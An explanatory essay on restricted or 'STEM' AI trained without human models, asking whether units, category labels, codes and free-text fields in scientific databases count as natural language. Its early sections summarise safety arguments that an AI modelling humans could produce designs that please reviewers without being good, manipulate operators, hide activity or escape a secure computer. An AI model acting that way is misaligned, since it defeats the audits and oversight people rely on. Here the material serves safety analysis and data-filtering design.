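# Do Units, Categorical Labels and Closed Vocabularies Count as Natural Language?

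## Why a restricted AI would need a line between data and language

Natural language is the ordinary language that people speak and write, such as English or Hindi. It overlaps a good deal with scientific data, such as instrument readings, sequences, coordinates and counts, although most people think of the two as separate. A row in a laboratory database holds numbers alongside units, category labels, codes and names that somebody had to choose.

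The overlap between data and language matters for some proposals in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. These proposals would train a scientific AI, called a *restricted AI*, only on chosen technical data so that it learns as little as possible about people. It should lack a *human model*, meaning anything it has learned that lets it predict what people think, want or do. Large language models learn detailed human models because a person wrote nearly every sentence in their training text and had a reason for writing it. A restricted AI would learn subjects such as chemistry from measurements instead, so someone has to decide what counts as a measurement.

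### The case for leaving people out

The usual reference for the idea is *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by the safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant (2019). It starts from the problem of checking an AI's work. Suppose engineers want an AI to design the transit system of a new city. They first test it on made-up city data, and its designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. How much should this reassure the engineers?

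If the system has no model of humans, looking good is fair evidence that a design is good, because the system had no way to aim for looks. If it has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that pleases reviewers but moves passengers badly. Such designs may also be easier to find than good ones. Kumar and Garrabrant explain this using mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and its auditors' judgement, which makes the audit less independent.

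Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. Engineers who repeatedly reject flawed designs and debug the system are selecting for systems that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a human model can optimise against its reviewers all the time.

Their next reason is ordinary programming error. Someone may implement a correct theory of safe AI wrongly, and the faulty system will probably misbehave in ways that depend on what it knows. In their toy case, a flipped sign makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective. If the objective is to solve puzzles, the result is a nuisance, but if it is an accurate account of human values, the result could be about as bad as possible. Hostile outsiders could also threaten human values to put pressure on a system designed to promote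 them.

A good psychological model of its operator would also make it easier for an AI to break out of a secure computer, hide its activity or talk the operator into something. In the essay's phrase, human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small mistake in building a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them. Someone looking inside a physics system might be able to tell whether it is reasoning about people at all, but telling honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning looks much harder.

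Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that tasks that seem independent of people still leak some information about the human motives behind them. A transit system, for example, is designed for human passengers. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it, and more if the setter tuned it to stand in for a practical human problem. This matters a great deal when choosing training data, because developers probably can't build a restricted AI with no information about people and can only limit how much it has.

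This fits awkwardly with their claim that designers should model humans either very well or not at all. If some modeling of humans is unavoidable, a defender of restricted AI has to believe that a small leak carries a small risk. That seems reasonable for audits, since mutual information comes in degrees, but it is less clear for manipulation, because a capable system might infer quite a lot from a few hints.

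### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020) named the idea STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* and described how to build it. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. During training, they use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what a network is computing, to check that it isn't modelling anything outside that domain. The main hope is that a system without complex models of human behaviour would be far less able to deceive people.

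Hubinger was not especially confident in the sandbox, because a model that considers only things inside the sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. In the limit, the most capable STEM AIs would probably also acquire goals that put them in conflict with people, although the absence of human models might make this easier to prevent.

The assessment of its usefulness is mixed. A STEM AI could work on protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses, and success on those might be worth more than anything a general system would offer. But it could not help make later AI systems safe, because its own safety depends on never thinking about people, and aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them. In the bad case, it would give the world powerful technology, some of which makes dangerous AI easier to build, without improving anyone's understanding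 of how to control such AI.

Hubinger's proposal depends largely on what counts as "abstract". A theorem can be written entirely in symbols, but a toxicity result or a tissue sample comes as a database record full of labels, and the proposal leaves open what to do with those labels.

### Accepting human models and managing them

The main objection is that useful AI will end up with human models whatever its designers intend, so effort should go into supervising those models. Kumar and Garrabrant raise part of this objection themselves. Written-out objectives tend to omit things people care about, and it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague request into a correct specification without modelling the person who made it. Human models may also improve performance.

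Oversight can also teach an AI about the people overseeing it. Grading only its results, such as whether a predicted structure matched the crystal, reveals little about the graders, while grading its reasoning reveals a good deal. If developers grade only results, the system knows less about them, but it also learns to reason in its own way with nobody correcting it. A sufficiently capable system with goals would also have reason to study people through whatever channel it had. This concern is greatest for systems far beyond human ability. A chemistry system somewhat better than human chemists would still have trouble deceiving its operators if it knew nothing about them.

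The Scientist AI, a project at Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, takes the other approach. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues keep human text because it contains so much knowledge of how the world works, but rewrite it so that every claim is attributed to its source, which they call contextualization. For example, "Newton has an apple" becomes a statement that Newton said so in 1666. If the internet filled up with assertions that the Earth is flat, a model trained on the rewritten text would learn more about the people making them, without necessarily treating the claim as true.

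That is nearly the opposite of a restricted AI, since the labels improve the AI's model of humans. Fornasiere and colleagues seek safety in a system with no goals of its own, and they withhold any training signal about how its predictions affect the world. If they are right that a system can have understanding without goals, the case for keeping an AI ignorant of people is weaker. Their work is still under way, and they describe part of the training method as an open problem.

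### Whether filtering keeps knowledge out

A restricted AI works only if a model doesn't learn what is left out of its training data. Since 2025 several groups have tested this on language models, mostly by leaving out dangerous biology or medicine, and the results are fairly encouraging.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Its stronger filter dropped any document containing two or more blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored at chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about the removed subject, with no visible loss on unrelated ones. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of the missing material. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times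 sooner. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge during pretraining. At one billion parameters, restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use the missing information when someone included it in the prompt. A restricted AI would have the same weakness if its users later attached conversational notes to their queries.

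These results may also not carry over fully to knowledge of people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but fails for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Knowledge of people isn't a tendency, but in ordinary text it isn't confined to a small share of documents either. Filtering may work better on technical databases if most of what they reveal about people is in a few kinds of field.

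A model can learn from even small amounts of text that get past a filter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from snippets scattered through English documents. Their own filter held up well, and worked better as models grew, but they warn that much larger models might learn a forbidden subject from the few examples that slip through. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931, with a classifier to catch anachronisms. The model still learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. They say such material can get in through wrong dates in the metadata, and through introductions and footnotes that later editors added. A restricted AI would also have trouble with the labels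 and notes around its data.

### What a rule of "no natural language" would remove

The table shows an invented record from a laboratory that grows mouse cells. Each row is a *field*, a named slot in the record.

| Field | Value | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|
| temperature | 37.0 | number |
| unit | °C | unit |
| tissue | liver | category label |
| process | GO:0042127 | opaque identifier |
| organism | *Mus musculus* | name |
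| note | Rerun Tuesday. First batch looked cloudy, and Dana wants clean numbers before the review. | free text |

An *opaque identifier* is a code whose characters don't indicate what it stands for. This one comes from the Gene Ontology, a shared catalogue of what genes do, and stands for the regulation of how cells multiply. *Free text* is a value that the person filling in the field may word as they like.

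Suppose an engineer has to strip the natural language out of a million such records. The note must be deleted on any reading of the rule. "Liver" is an English word, so a filter that deletes dictionary words would also remove the only direct indication of where the cells came from. The engineer could replace the word with an arbitrary number, such as 17. That removes the English but keeps the grouping, so a model could still learn that samples marked 17 behave alike. It also keeps somebody's decision to sort tissues this way. That decision hardly matters here, because the liver is anatomically distinct, but it would matter more for a category that people defined for their own purposes.

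A filter that checks words against an English dictionary would accept *Mus musculus* as data, but one that uses a Latin dictionary would reject it as language, because it means roughly "mouse, little mouse". The symbol °C abbreviates a Swedish astronomer's surname, and it is unclear whether that makes it a word. An identifier from a public catalogue passes every test that looks only at its characters, but if the training data also includes the catalogue, the model can look up the English phrase behind the identifier.

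The number remains after all the language is removed, but it may not be much use by then. The field names "temperature" and "unit" are also English, and an engineer who deletes them is left with a column of 37.0s that could measure anything. A model might work out what the column measures from its relations to other columns. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) further trained a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could then state that the city was Paris. That model had already learned a lot of geography from ordinary text, which a restricted AI would not have done. Still, the same kind of inference that recovers a missing heading could reveal the human working week from a column of dates.

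### The two errors

The engineer can go wrong by discarding useful science or by admitting knowledge of people, and the note in the sample record creates both risks. If the engineer deletes it, the model has no record that the first batch was cloudy and treats a suspect measurement as sound. Keeping the note gives the model information about weeks, colleagues and reviews, including the fact that people like clean numbers before a review, which a reviewer hoping for an independent audit would prefer to keep out of the system.

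Rathi and Radford measured a trade-off of this kind. They wanted models that knew biology but not medicine, and they varied how much text the filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. Removing more medicine always made the models somewhat worse at biology. The loss was smaller when they removed single tokens rather than whole documents, which suggests that an engineer should strip fields, or parts of fields, before discarding whole records. In their largest models, learning medicine took about 7,000 times as much compute after token removal, against about 30 times after document removal. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and deliberately adding a little more error made the filter noticeably worse. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) likewise names good labels at scale as the critical difficulty.

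Removing too much is also easier to notice than removing too little. If the filter removes useful science, the system makes poor predictions, but a chemistry benchmark may not detect unwanted knowledge of people. That is a reason to filter aggressively, as long as the system remains worth having.

All these experiments separate one subject from another within English prose. Very little has been written on whether a unit, a category label or a code counts as natural language for the purposes of a restricted AI. The evidence has to come from linguistics, machine learning and database standards, which have long separated codes from free text for other reasons. That work suggests four things to test: whether a vocabulary is closed, whether its expressions are built from parts, whether its symbols come from English, and whether they carry information about human concepts.

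## Four tests for telling language from data

To sort fields into language and data, an engineer can run each of the four tests below on the values in one field, such as the tissue column of the mouse-cell database, and get a number or a verdict. The tests often give conflicting results for the same field because people mean several different things by "language".

### Closure

People writing ordinary English keep bringing in new words. Linguists measure how fast by going through a collection of text and counting the running words (*tokens*) and the different words (*types*). "The cell and the nucleus" has five tokens and four types. Plotting types against tokens gives a curve that climbs steeply at first, when nearly every word is new, then more slowly as words start to repeat. If the curve goes flat, the vocabulary has stopped growing, which is called *closure*.

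Linguists use closure to recognise a *sublanguage*, the restricted form of a natural language that specialists use within one subject. A sublanguage develops without being designed, when experts keep writing to each other about the same narrow subject in the same kind of situation, as doctors do in discharge summaries. Its vocabulary is small, and its grammar often has patterns that would look odd elsewhere. Zellig Harris and colleagues argued in 1989, from a study of immunology, that scientific writing works like this. If they were right, even the prose in a scientific database might be fairly closed.

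In their textbook *Corpus Linguistics* (2001), McEnery and Wilson measured closure in IBM technical manuals, Hansard (the record of the Canadian Parliament) and a collection of fiction. Temnikova and Cohen (2013) summarise the results in *Recognizing sublanguages in scientific journal articles through closure properties*. Each different word appeared an average of 140 times in the manuals, 53 times in Hansard and 17 times in the fiction, and only the manuals' vocabulary growth curve levelled off.

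Temnikova and Cohen tested whether research papers behave like the manuals. They used 70 full articles on mouse genomics (CRAFT), 1,999 abstracts on the proteins that switch genes on and off in human blood cells (GENIA), and a sample of general English from the British National Corpus. The two scientific curves began to flatten after about 50,000 words but never levelled off, while the curve for general English was still climbing fast at the end. In *Measuring Closure Properties of Patent Sublanguages* (2013), Temnikova, Hailu and colleagues then repeated the test on American patents.

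| Collection | Words read | Types to tokens | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM manuals | 200,000 | 1:140 | McEnery and Wilson |
| Hansard | 200,000 | 1:53 | McEnery and Wilson |
| Fiction | 200,000 | 1:17 | McEnery and Wilson |
| General English | 453,377 | 1:12.65 | Temnikova and Cohen |
| CRAFT | 453,377 | 1:23.08 | Temnikova and Cohen |
| GENIA | 448,843 | 1:19.03 | Temnikova and Cohen |
| General English | 1,000,000 | 1:18.20 | Temnikova and colleagues |
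| Semiconductor patents | 1,000,000 | 1:65.23 | Temnikova and colleagues |
| Drug and cosmetic patents | 1,000,000 | 1:27.87 | Temnikova and colleagues |

The ratio makes a poor threshold because it rises as a sample of any text gets longer. In the two rows for general English, it rose from 12.65 to 18.20 mainly because the second sample was longer. The older figures also need caution. A ratio of 1:17 in 200,000 words of fiction implies nearly 11,800 different words, yet the same summary counts only 11,638 different pairs of a word with its part of speech. Every word has at least one part of speech, so those two numbers can't come from the same sample. The manuals are the most repetitive collection on either count.

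The vocabulary of the patents on drugs and cosmetics showed no sign of closing even after a million words. Temnikova and colleagues do not explain why, but a likely reason is that chemists keep making new compounds, and each one needs a name. If so, chemistry in particular is unlikely to have a closed vocabulary.

Sentence patterns hardly repeat in any of these collections. Temnikova and Cohen reduced each sentence to its sequence of parts of speech, so that "the cell divides" and "the nucleus shrinks" would count as one type. They found only 1.14 sentences per type in CRAFT and 1.11 in GENIA, against 1.03 in general English. The figure for the IBM manuals was 1.66, probably because their sentences are half as long and IBM may have given its writers rules about which constructions to use. Very routine writing can close at this level, as Bulgarian hospital summaries did according to Temnikova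 and colleagues. Scientists writing papers, however, seem to use a smaller stock of words than other people and to combine them about as freely.

An engineer running the test on a field should count whole values rather than words. Dividing the number of values that have occurred exactly once by the number of records read gives a convenient estimate of the chance that the next record will contain a new value. If a million tissue entries use 64 different values and each occurs many times, the estimate is zero. If 300,000 of a million notes are unique, the estimate is 30%.

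The best argument for closure is that it limits what anyone can put into the field. With 64 permitted values, an entry can carry at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information, and a reviewer can read the whole list in a few minutes and remove any value that concerns people. Nobody can mention Dana or the review in such a field. To get the same assurance about free text, the reviewer would have to read all one million notes.

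Numbers distort the count, though, because a column of precise temperatures keeps producing new values. A naive count therefore makes thermometer readings look more like language than the word "liver". Temnikova and Cohen suggest replacing every number with a single marker before counting, and an engineer would have to do the same. The result also depends on what one counts. English closes almost at once if one counts letters, and a fixed list of unit symbols can form endless expressions.

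### Compositionality

An expression is *compositional* if its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Numerals are a clean example. Anyone who knows the ten digits and the rule about places can read 4,817 without having met it before, and knows that 37 and 73 are different numbers even though they share their digits. Chemical formulas work similarly. C₆H₁₂O₆ means six carbon atoms, twelve hydrogens and six oxygens, and a chemist can read off the contents of a molecule that nobody has made yet. (The formula doesn't give the arrangement of the atoms. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are both C₂H₆O.)

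The letters in "liver" contribute nothing to its meaning, so a reader who knows every other organ in a list still has to learn this one separately. There is also normally no rule for combining it with other entries. Kuhn, in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2014), uses this to distinguish a controlled vocabulary from a *controlled natural language*. A controlled vocabulary is a published list of permitted terms, with no way of combining them into sentences. A controlled natural language is a constructed language based on a natural one, but with a restricted vocabulary, grammar or meaning.

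An engineer can test a field by hiding some of its values, giving a written list of the parts and rules to a person or program that has never seen those values, and checking how many the person or program interprets correctly. A column of numerals should score close to 100%, and a column of one-word labels should score close to zero. Many fields will score somewhere in between, because scientific vocabularies contain many phrases, whose meanings are often only partly predictable from their words.

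This test matters for a restricted AI because much of what language reveals about people comes from combining words. In the note about the cloudy batch, "Dana", "wants", "clean" and "numbers" would each be fairly harmless as an entry in a list, but the sentence that joins them reveals somebody's motive. A single entry in a field that can only name things can't do that.

As it stands, the compositionality test gets the easy cases backwards. Numerals are more compositional than English, which is full of idioms such as "red herring", and formal logic is even more compositional than numerals. An engineer who removed every compositional field would lose the measurements and keep the category labels.

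It seems better to ask what the combinations can express. Kuhn grades languages on their ability to generalise over individuals ("every sample"), relate two things, state if–then rules, deny something, and generalise over concepts themselves. Propositional logic, which only joins whole statements with words like "and" and "not", is in the lowest of five classes. First-order logic, which adds "every" and relations between things, is in the middle, and English is at the top. Numerals and chemical formulas have almost none of these abilities, so this version of the test counts them as data again.

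Even then, expressive power only makes it possible to describe people. First-order logic can express wants(Dana, clean_numbers) as easily as a statement about enzymes. Whether it is used to describe people depends on the words somebody supplies.

### English-derived tokens

The simplest test for English uses a word list. A program splits a value at spaces, digits and punctuation marks, lowercases the pieces, looks each one up, and reports the share it finds. "Liver" scores 100% and GO:0042127 scores zero, unless the list includes "go".

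Sub-word overlap is meant to catch the many words in databases that a word list would miss because people abbreviate them or run them together. The program cuts each value into short runs of letters, say four at a time, and checks how many of the runs occur inside English words. A field named "tempC" isn't in the dictionary, but its first four letters also begin "temperature". They occur in "contempt" too, so the method produces false matches. Shorter runs produce more false matches, while longer runs miss more abbreviations. Somebody has to choose the run length and the score that counts as English, and I know of no principle for setting either.

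The main advantage is that a program can check a billion values this way without judging what they mean. Spelling also matters because it affects whether the restricted AI can connect its data to other English. If a stray English sentence about livers gets past the filter or arrives in a prompt, a label spelled "liver" lets the AI connect that sentence with everything it has learned from the tissue column, but a label spelled "17" does not.

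English words are a poor guide to whether something works like English. COBOL, an old programming language for business, uses statements such as PERFORM P WITH TEST BEFORE, where nearly every token is an English word. Kuhn doesn't count it as a controlled natural language because its statements don't follow English grammar. A filter that checked text against a list of English words would wrongly delete a COBOL program as natural language and fail to catch a diary in Finnish.

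### Information about people

The fourth test asks what a label reveals about people beyond what the measured thing already reveals. This is its *excess human information*, and information theory gives a way to write it down. Let X be the measured thing, L the label that somebody attached to it, and H some fact about people. Write Ent for *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty, which is −Σ p log₂ p over the possible answers. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has an entropy of zero. Then

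I(H; L | X) = Ent(H | X) − Ent(H | X, L)

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the people after seeing only the measurement, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after the observer also sees the label. The difference is how much information the label adds about the people.

Suppose the mouse-cell record has a quality flag, which a technician sets to "pass" or "repeat" after looking at the sample. X is the cloudiness reading, L is the flag, and H is whether the technician was in a hurry. An observer who sees only the reading might put the chance that the technician was in a hurry at one half, which is one bit of uncertainty. If also seeing the flag lets the observer guess right nine times out of ten, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the excess human information is about 0.53 bits per record.

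Suppose a computer sets the flag by a known rule, such as "repeat" whenever the reading is above 5. Anyone with the reading could have worked out the flag, so the excess is zero. But a person chose the number 5, and a model that wasn't given the rule could infer it from the records, along with something about what the laboratory tolerates. To count this information, the engineer has to apply the formula to the whole column and treat the rule as unknown. If ten cutoffs were equally plausible beforehand, the column can reveal at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, however many records it contains. A flag that technicians set by judgement can reveal more with every new record, so it is the bigger worry in a large database.

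The argument for this test is that it measures what a restricted AI is supposed to lack. It uses mutual information, as Kumar and Garrabrant did when they framed their worry about audits. It also doesn't depend on how labels are spelled. Replacing "liver" with 17 keeps the records grouped the same way, so I(H; L | X) is unchanged, even though the field now passes the English-token test.

A low score doesn't make a record safe, however. The total that a record reveals is

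I(H; X, L) = I(H; X) + I(H; L | X)

and the first part comes from the measurement itself. A trace of caffeine in a blood sample says something about the donor's morning whatever label it carries. Rules about labels can only reduce the second part.

Nobody can compute the formula for every fact about people, because there is no finite list of them. An engineer would instead pick some facts that matter, such as who made the entry or whether they expected a review, and train two predictors, one given X alone and one given both X and L. The gap between their average errors, measured in bits, estimates the excess. If the gap is zero, the label didn't help those predictors with those facts, but a better predictor might still benefit from it. This test comes closest to the real concern, but it is the hardest to run, and its result has no natural cutoff.

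### A scale of naturalness

The difference between language and data may be a matter of degree. Kuhn's survey covers 100 controlled languages based on English, from those used in aircraft maintenance manuals to notations for logic, and rates each one on precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity (PENS). Each dimension has five classes. English is P1E5N5S1, which puts it in the lowest class for precision and simplicity and the highest for expressiveness and naturalness. Propositional logic is the reverse, P5E1N1S5.

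Naturalness is the dimension that matters most here. It grades how easily an ordinary speaker can read and understand a text in the language.

| Class | What it looks like | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Mostly symbols, brackets or unnatural keywords, though natural words may serve as names | Propositional logic, first-order logic |
| N2 | Natural words are essential, but the structure is unnatural and speakers usually can't follow it | COBOL, Manchester OWL syntax |
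| N3 | Mostly natural, and speakers largely understand it, but the sentences aren't well formed | Air traffic control phraseology |
| N4 | Single sentences are good English, but longer texts are clumsy | Syllogisms, Attempto Controlled English |
| N5 | Whole texts read naturally | Basic English, ordinary English |

Manchester OWL syntax is a notation for defining categories with words like "not" and "some" instead of logical symbols. Attempto Controlled English is a subset of English that a program can translate into logic. Basic English, which dates from 1930, is meant to need only 850 root words. Kuhn requires a controlled natural language to reach at least N3, but deliberately leaves parts of the definition vague because a strict line seemed neither possible nor desirable.

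When Kuhn plotted the controlled languages, they formed a single scattered cloud between English and logic, with no gap dividing it in two. Languages that are more natural tend to be more expressive (a rank correlation of 0.77) and less precise (−0.67). This fits the intuition that as a notation becomes more like English, it can express more but is harder for a machine to interpret.

This is decent evidence that the difference is one of degree, with two reservations. Kuhn looked for languages that lie between English and logic, so it isn't surprising that the survey found some. The scheme also grades whole languages, whereas an engineer has to decide about individual fields, and a field such as a tissue column has no grammar to grade. The nearest fit for that column is probably N1, where natural words can appear as names but the notation doesn't require them.

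Air traffic control shows that the grade may matter little for a restricted AI. Kuhn's 2013 talk *Controlled Natural Language and Opportunities for Standardization* includes this warning to a pilot: "Flock of geese, one o'clock, seven miles, northbound, last reported at four thousand." The warning belongs to N3, so it counts as a controlled natural language, but it is also very nearly a database row, with columns for object, direction, distance, heading and altitude. Rewriting it as a row would lower it to N1 or N2 and remove hardly any information about geese or people.

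A field's naturalness, or how much it resembles English, is a separate measurement from how much it reveals about people. The language of syllogisms, for example, consists of a few patterns such as "Every A is a B" and "Some A is not a B", and Kuhn gives it the top grade for precision and the lowest for expressiveness. Depending on the nouns, these patterns can still produce "Every whale is a mammal" or "Some surgeon is a coward".

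### The Indus signs and the search for a cutoff

Even if the difference is one of degree, a developer might hope for a statistic that sorts the fields without anyone having to understand them. Archaeologists have spent years on a version of this problem. The Indus civilisation, in what is now Pakistan and north-western India, left several thousand short inscriptions between about 2600 and 1900 BCE. They average five signs each, nobody has found a bilingual text, and scholars disagree about whether the signs record a language or work more like emblems.

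Rao, Yadav and colleagues, in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script* (2009), approached the question through *conditional entropy*, which measures how freely one sign can follow another:

C = −Σᵢ P(i) Σⱼ P(j | i) log P(j | i)

P(i) is how often sign i occurs, and P(j | i) is how often sign j comes directly after it. C is zero if each sign has only one possible successor, and highest if every sign is equally likely to follow any other. Languages should fall in between, since grammar restricts word order without fully determining it.

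The Indus signs scored in the same range as Sumerian, Old Tamil, Sanskrit and English. DNA and protein sequences scored higher, and a Fortran computer program scored lower. The comparison with other sign systems was the weak point, because Rao and colleagues represented them with artificial datasets. They used a randomly ordered dataset for the markings on prehistoric Vinča pottery from south-eastern Europe and a rigidly ordered one for the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones.

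In *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (2014), Sproat measured real nonlinguistic systems and compared them with fourteen writing systems. The nonlinguistic systems included the Vinča markings, the boundary stones, Pictish carvings from Scotland, totem poles, the painted stars on Pennsylvania barns, weather-forecast icons and Asian emoticons. Conditional entropy did not separate the two groups. The boundary stones, which were supposed to be rigid, had the highest score, and Chinese had the lowest. Small samples inflate entropy, and the stones supply only 939 symbols, but a check on Arabic texts of different lengths suggested that sample size couldn't explain the whole result.

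The method of Lee, Jonathan and Ziman (2010) did no better. They used a pair of related statistics to argue that the Pictish carvings were writing. Their cutoff also classified six of Sproat's seven non-linguistic systems as writing, and it classified the barn stars, which are purely decorative, as an alphabet.

Sproat got better results with a measure of repetition. Of all the symbols in a text that repeat an earlier one, it is the share that stand right next to the symbol they repeat. In the sequence A A B A C D B there are three repeats and one of them is adjacent, so the score is 1/3. Writing tends to score low, because sounds and words usually recur at a distance. A cutoff of 0.10 misplaced only Sumerian and the boundary stones, and left Egyptian and the emoticons borderline. When Sproat trained classifiers on all the statistics together and tested them on systems they hadn't seen, they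 were right 80% of the time, compared with 66% for always answering "writing".

Repetition and the one useful statistic from Lee and colleagues both correlate with text length, and non-linguistic texts tend to be short. Sumerian failed the repetition test because Sproat's sample happened to divide it into short pieces.

Rao's group never accepted that this refuted them. In *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language* (2010), a reply to an earlier attack by Sproat, they compare their result to glimpsing stripes in the jungle, which makes a tiger more likely even though the animal could be a zebra. They add that the Indus signs run in lines, have a consistent direction and carry small modifying marks, as writing does. In *On statistical measures and ancient writing systems* (2015), they say that Sproat misunderstood their approach and stand by their findings.

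The tiger argument is right as far as it goes, but how far it goes depends on how many other animals have stripes. A result changes the odds that something is language by the ratio

P(result | language) / P(result | not language)

If emblems, totem poles and weather icons produce language-like entropy about as often as languages do, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and finding such entropy should hardly change anyone's view of whether a system is language. Sproat's comparison suggests that this is roughly the case, although seven systems is a small sample. Sproat also points out that the boundary stones, which everyone agrees aren't writing, share most of the extra features on Rao's list.

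Researchers still dispute whether the Indus signs represent language. *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* (2026) compares the signs with computer models of non-linguistic systems on several features at once, rather than relying on single numbers. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports that a new preprint claims to have decoded the language and that other researchers are contesting it.

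The most relevant recent work for databases is *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (2026). It examines the published statistics using texts that each record a dedication, an office, an entitlement or an administrative event, but encode no language. These texts closely resemble database rows, since people chose the symbols and the symbols mean something, but they don't represent sentences. The paper doesn't call the statistics worthless, but argues that anyone who infers language from them now bears the burden of proof.

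A purely statistical cutoff would probably do worse on databases than it has on inscriptions. Most fields hold a single symbol, so there is no next symbol for conditional entropy to measure and no repetition to count. A cutoff based largely on length would let through "liver", °C and a two-word note reading "Dana upset". The best cutoff would also change with the examples used to set it, as it did for Lee and colleagues. Even Sproat's 80% accuracy would mean 200,000 wrong decisions in a million.

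Engineers, unlike archaeologists, can usually look up what the symbols mean. Statistics still seem well suited to the smaller job of detecting when people start writing free text in a column meant for labels. If the number of different values in a tissue column has been flat for years and suddenly starts to climb, somebody has probably begun typing notes into it.

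## Units of measure: a fixed list that generates endless expressions

Unit symbols can be ambiguous. In two older standards for computer messages, the letters PEV could mean either petavolts or pico-electronvolts. *The Unified Code for Units of Measure* (Schadow and McDonald, 2024) sets out a system, UCUM, meant to prevent such clashes. UCUM gives computers a way to write the units now used in science, engineering and business, and several standards for health records rely on it. It is a good first case for the four tests because its grammar is short and its commentary openly identifies the parts that exist only because people insisted on them.

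### How to read a unit expression

Every expression starts from *unit atoms*, the indivisible symbols in UCUM's tables, such as m for metre, g for gram and K for kelvin. Some atoms can take a *prefix* that multiplies them by a power of ten, as k does for a thousand. A full stop multiplies, a slash divides, and an integer straight after a unit raises it to that power. A program would read kg.m/s2 like this:

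1. It splits the expression at the operators, which gives kg, m and s2.
2. It looks up kg and finds no such atom, so it takes the longest prefix that leaves a valid atom. That gives k and g, or 1,000 grams.
3. It finds m in the table, and reads s2 as the atom s with an exponent of 2.
4. It works from left to right: 1,000 grams, times metres, divided by seconds squared.

The result is the newton, the standard unit of force. The program can store it as one number and seven exponents, one for each of UCUM's base units (metre, second, gram, radian, kelvin, coulomb and candela). For the newton, these are 1,000 and (1, −2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Other spellings, such as N or m.kg.s-2, reduce to the same number and exponents.

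Doctors measure blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, which UCUM writes as mm[Hg]. This expression contains no operators, so the program looks it up in the table directly. The first m is the prefix milli, and the rest, m[Hg], is a single atom, a metre of mercury, equal to 133.322 kilopascals. One mm[Hg] is therefore about 0.133 kPa, and a reading of 120 is about 16 kPa. The expression stands for a pressure, although a reader who took mm to mean millimetres and [Hg] to mean mercury would expect a length.

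Someone with the tables and the rules could interpret nearly any new expression correctly, so UCUM does about as well as numerals on the compositionality test. But the rules don't always match how people usually read units. The program works from left to right, so J/kg.K means joules per kilogram, multiplied by kelvins, while many people would read it as joules per kilogram per kelvin. A reader has to learn each atom separately, as with "liver".

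### Closed symbols, open expressions

New symbols can be added to UCUM's tables only in a new release, and releases are rare. Version 2.2 was the first since May 2017, and the UCUM release notes list only two new units, both for measuring the cloudiness of liquids. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) publishes the official guide to the modern metric system, *The International System of Units (SI)* (2019). The guide gained four prefixes in 2022, including quetta for 10³⁰, but UCUM's decimal prefixes still stop at yotta, or 10²⁴.

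The number of possible expressions, however, is unlimited, because an exponent can be any integer. Schadow and McDonald note that most units in practical use have exponents between −4 and 4. Even within that range, seven base units allow 9⁷ = 4,782,969 combinations, without varying the size of the unit. The grammar can also express units missing from the tables. UCUM has no quettagram, but 10*30.g means the same thing, since 10* is an atom for the number ten.

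So only the set of symbols is closed, not the set of expressions, and whether that matters depends on why closure is required. A real unit column would probably stop producing new values after a few dozen. But a reviewer who could read a list of 64 tissues can't read an infinite list of permitted units. The reviewer can still read the few hundred atoms and check the grammar, which does very little with them. Leaving aside annotations and a group of units that have no conversions, an expression gives only the size and dimensions of a unit, so it can't express that Dana wants clean numbers.

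UCUM allows an integer in place of a unit, so 5550142.m is a valid expression, and the number in it could be somebody's telephone number. An engineer can prevent this by accepting only expressions on an approved list, much as UCUM lets simple systems keep a fixed table of expressions and compare them character by character. However, the system will then reject some legitimate units. OBO Academy's *Units of Measurement*, a tutorial for people who build biological databases, warns that it is hard to draw a reasonable boundary around the units somebody might want.

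The spelling of a unit can also leak information, though less of it. If one laboratory's software always writes m/s2 and another's always writes m.s-2, the spelling reveals where a record came from. OBO Academy describes a tool that avoids this by rewriting each unit in a single normal form, with exponents instead of slashes and the parts in a fixed order.

The English-token test gives almost random results on the atoms. "Bar" and "bit" are English words but "mol" and "kat" are not, and the symbol for a year, "a", matches the indefinite article. The word list would also miss [pouce], the French inch, although "pouce" is a French word.

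### Notes in curly braces

Biologists and doctors often want a unit to show what they counted as well as how much. In UCUM, they can add an *annotation* in curly braces, such as {RBC} for red blood cells. The annotation can contain any printable ASCII characters except spaces and curly braces, so even an English phrase joined by underscores, such as {counted_by_hand}, is a valid unit equal to 1.

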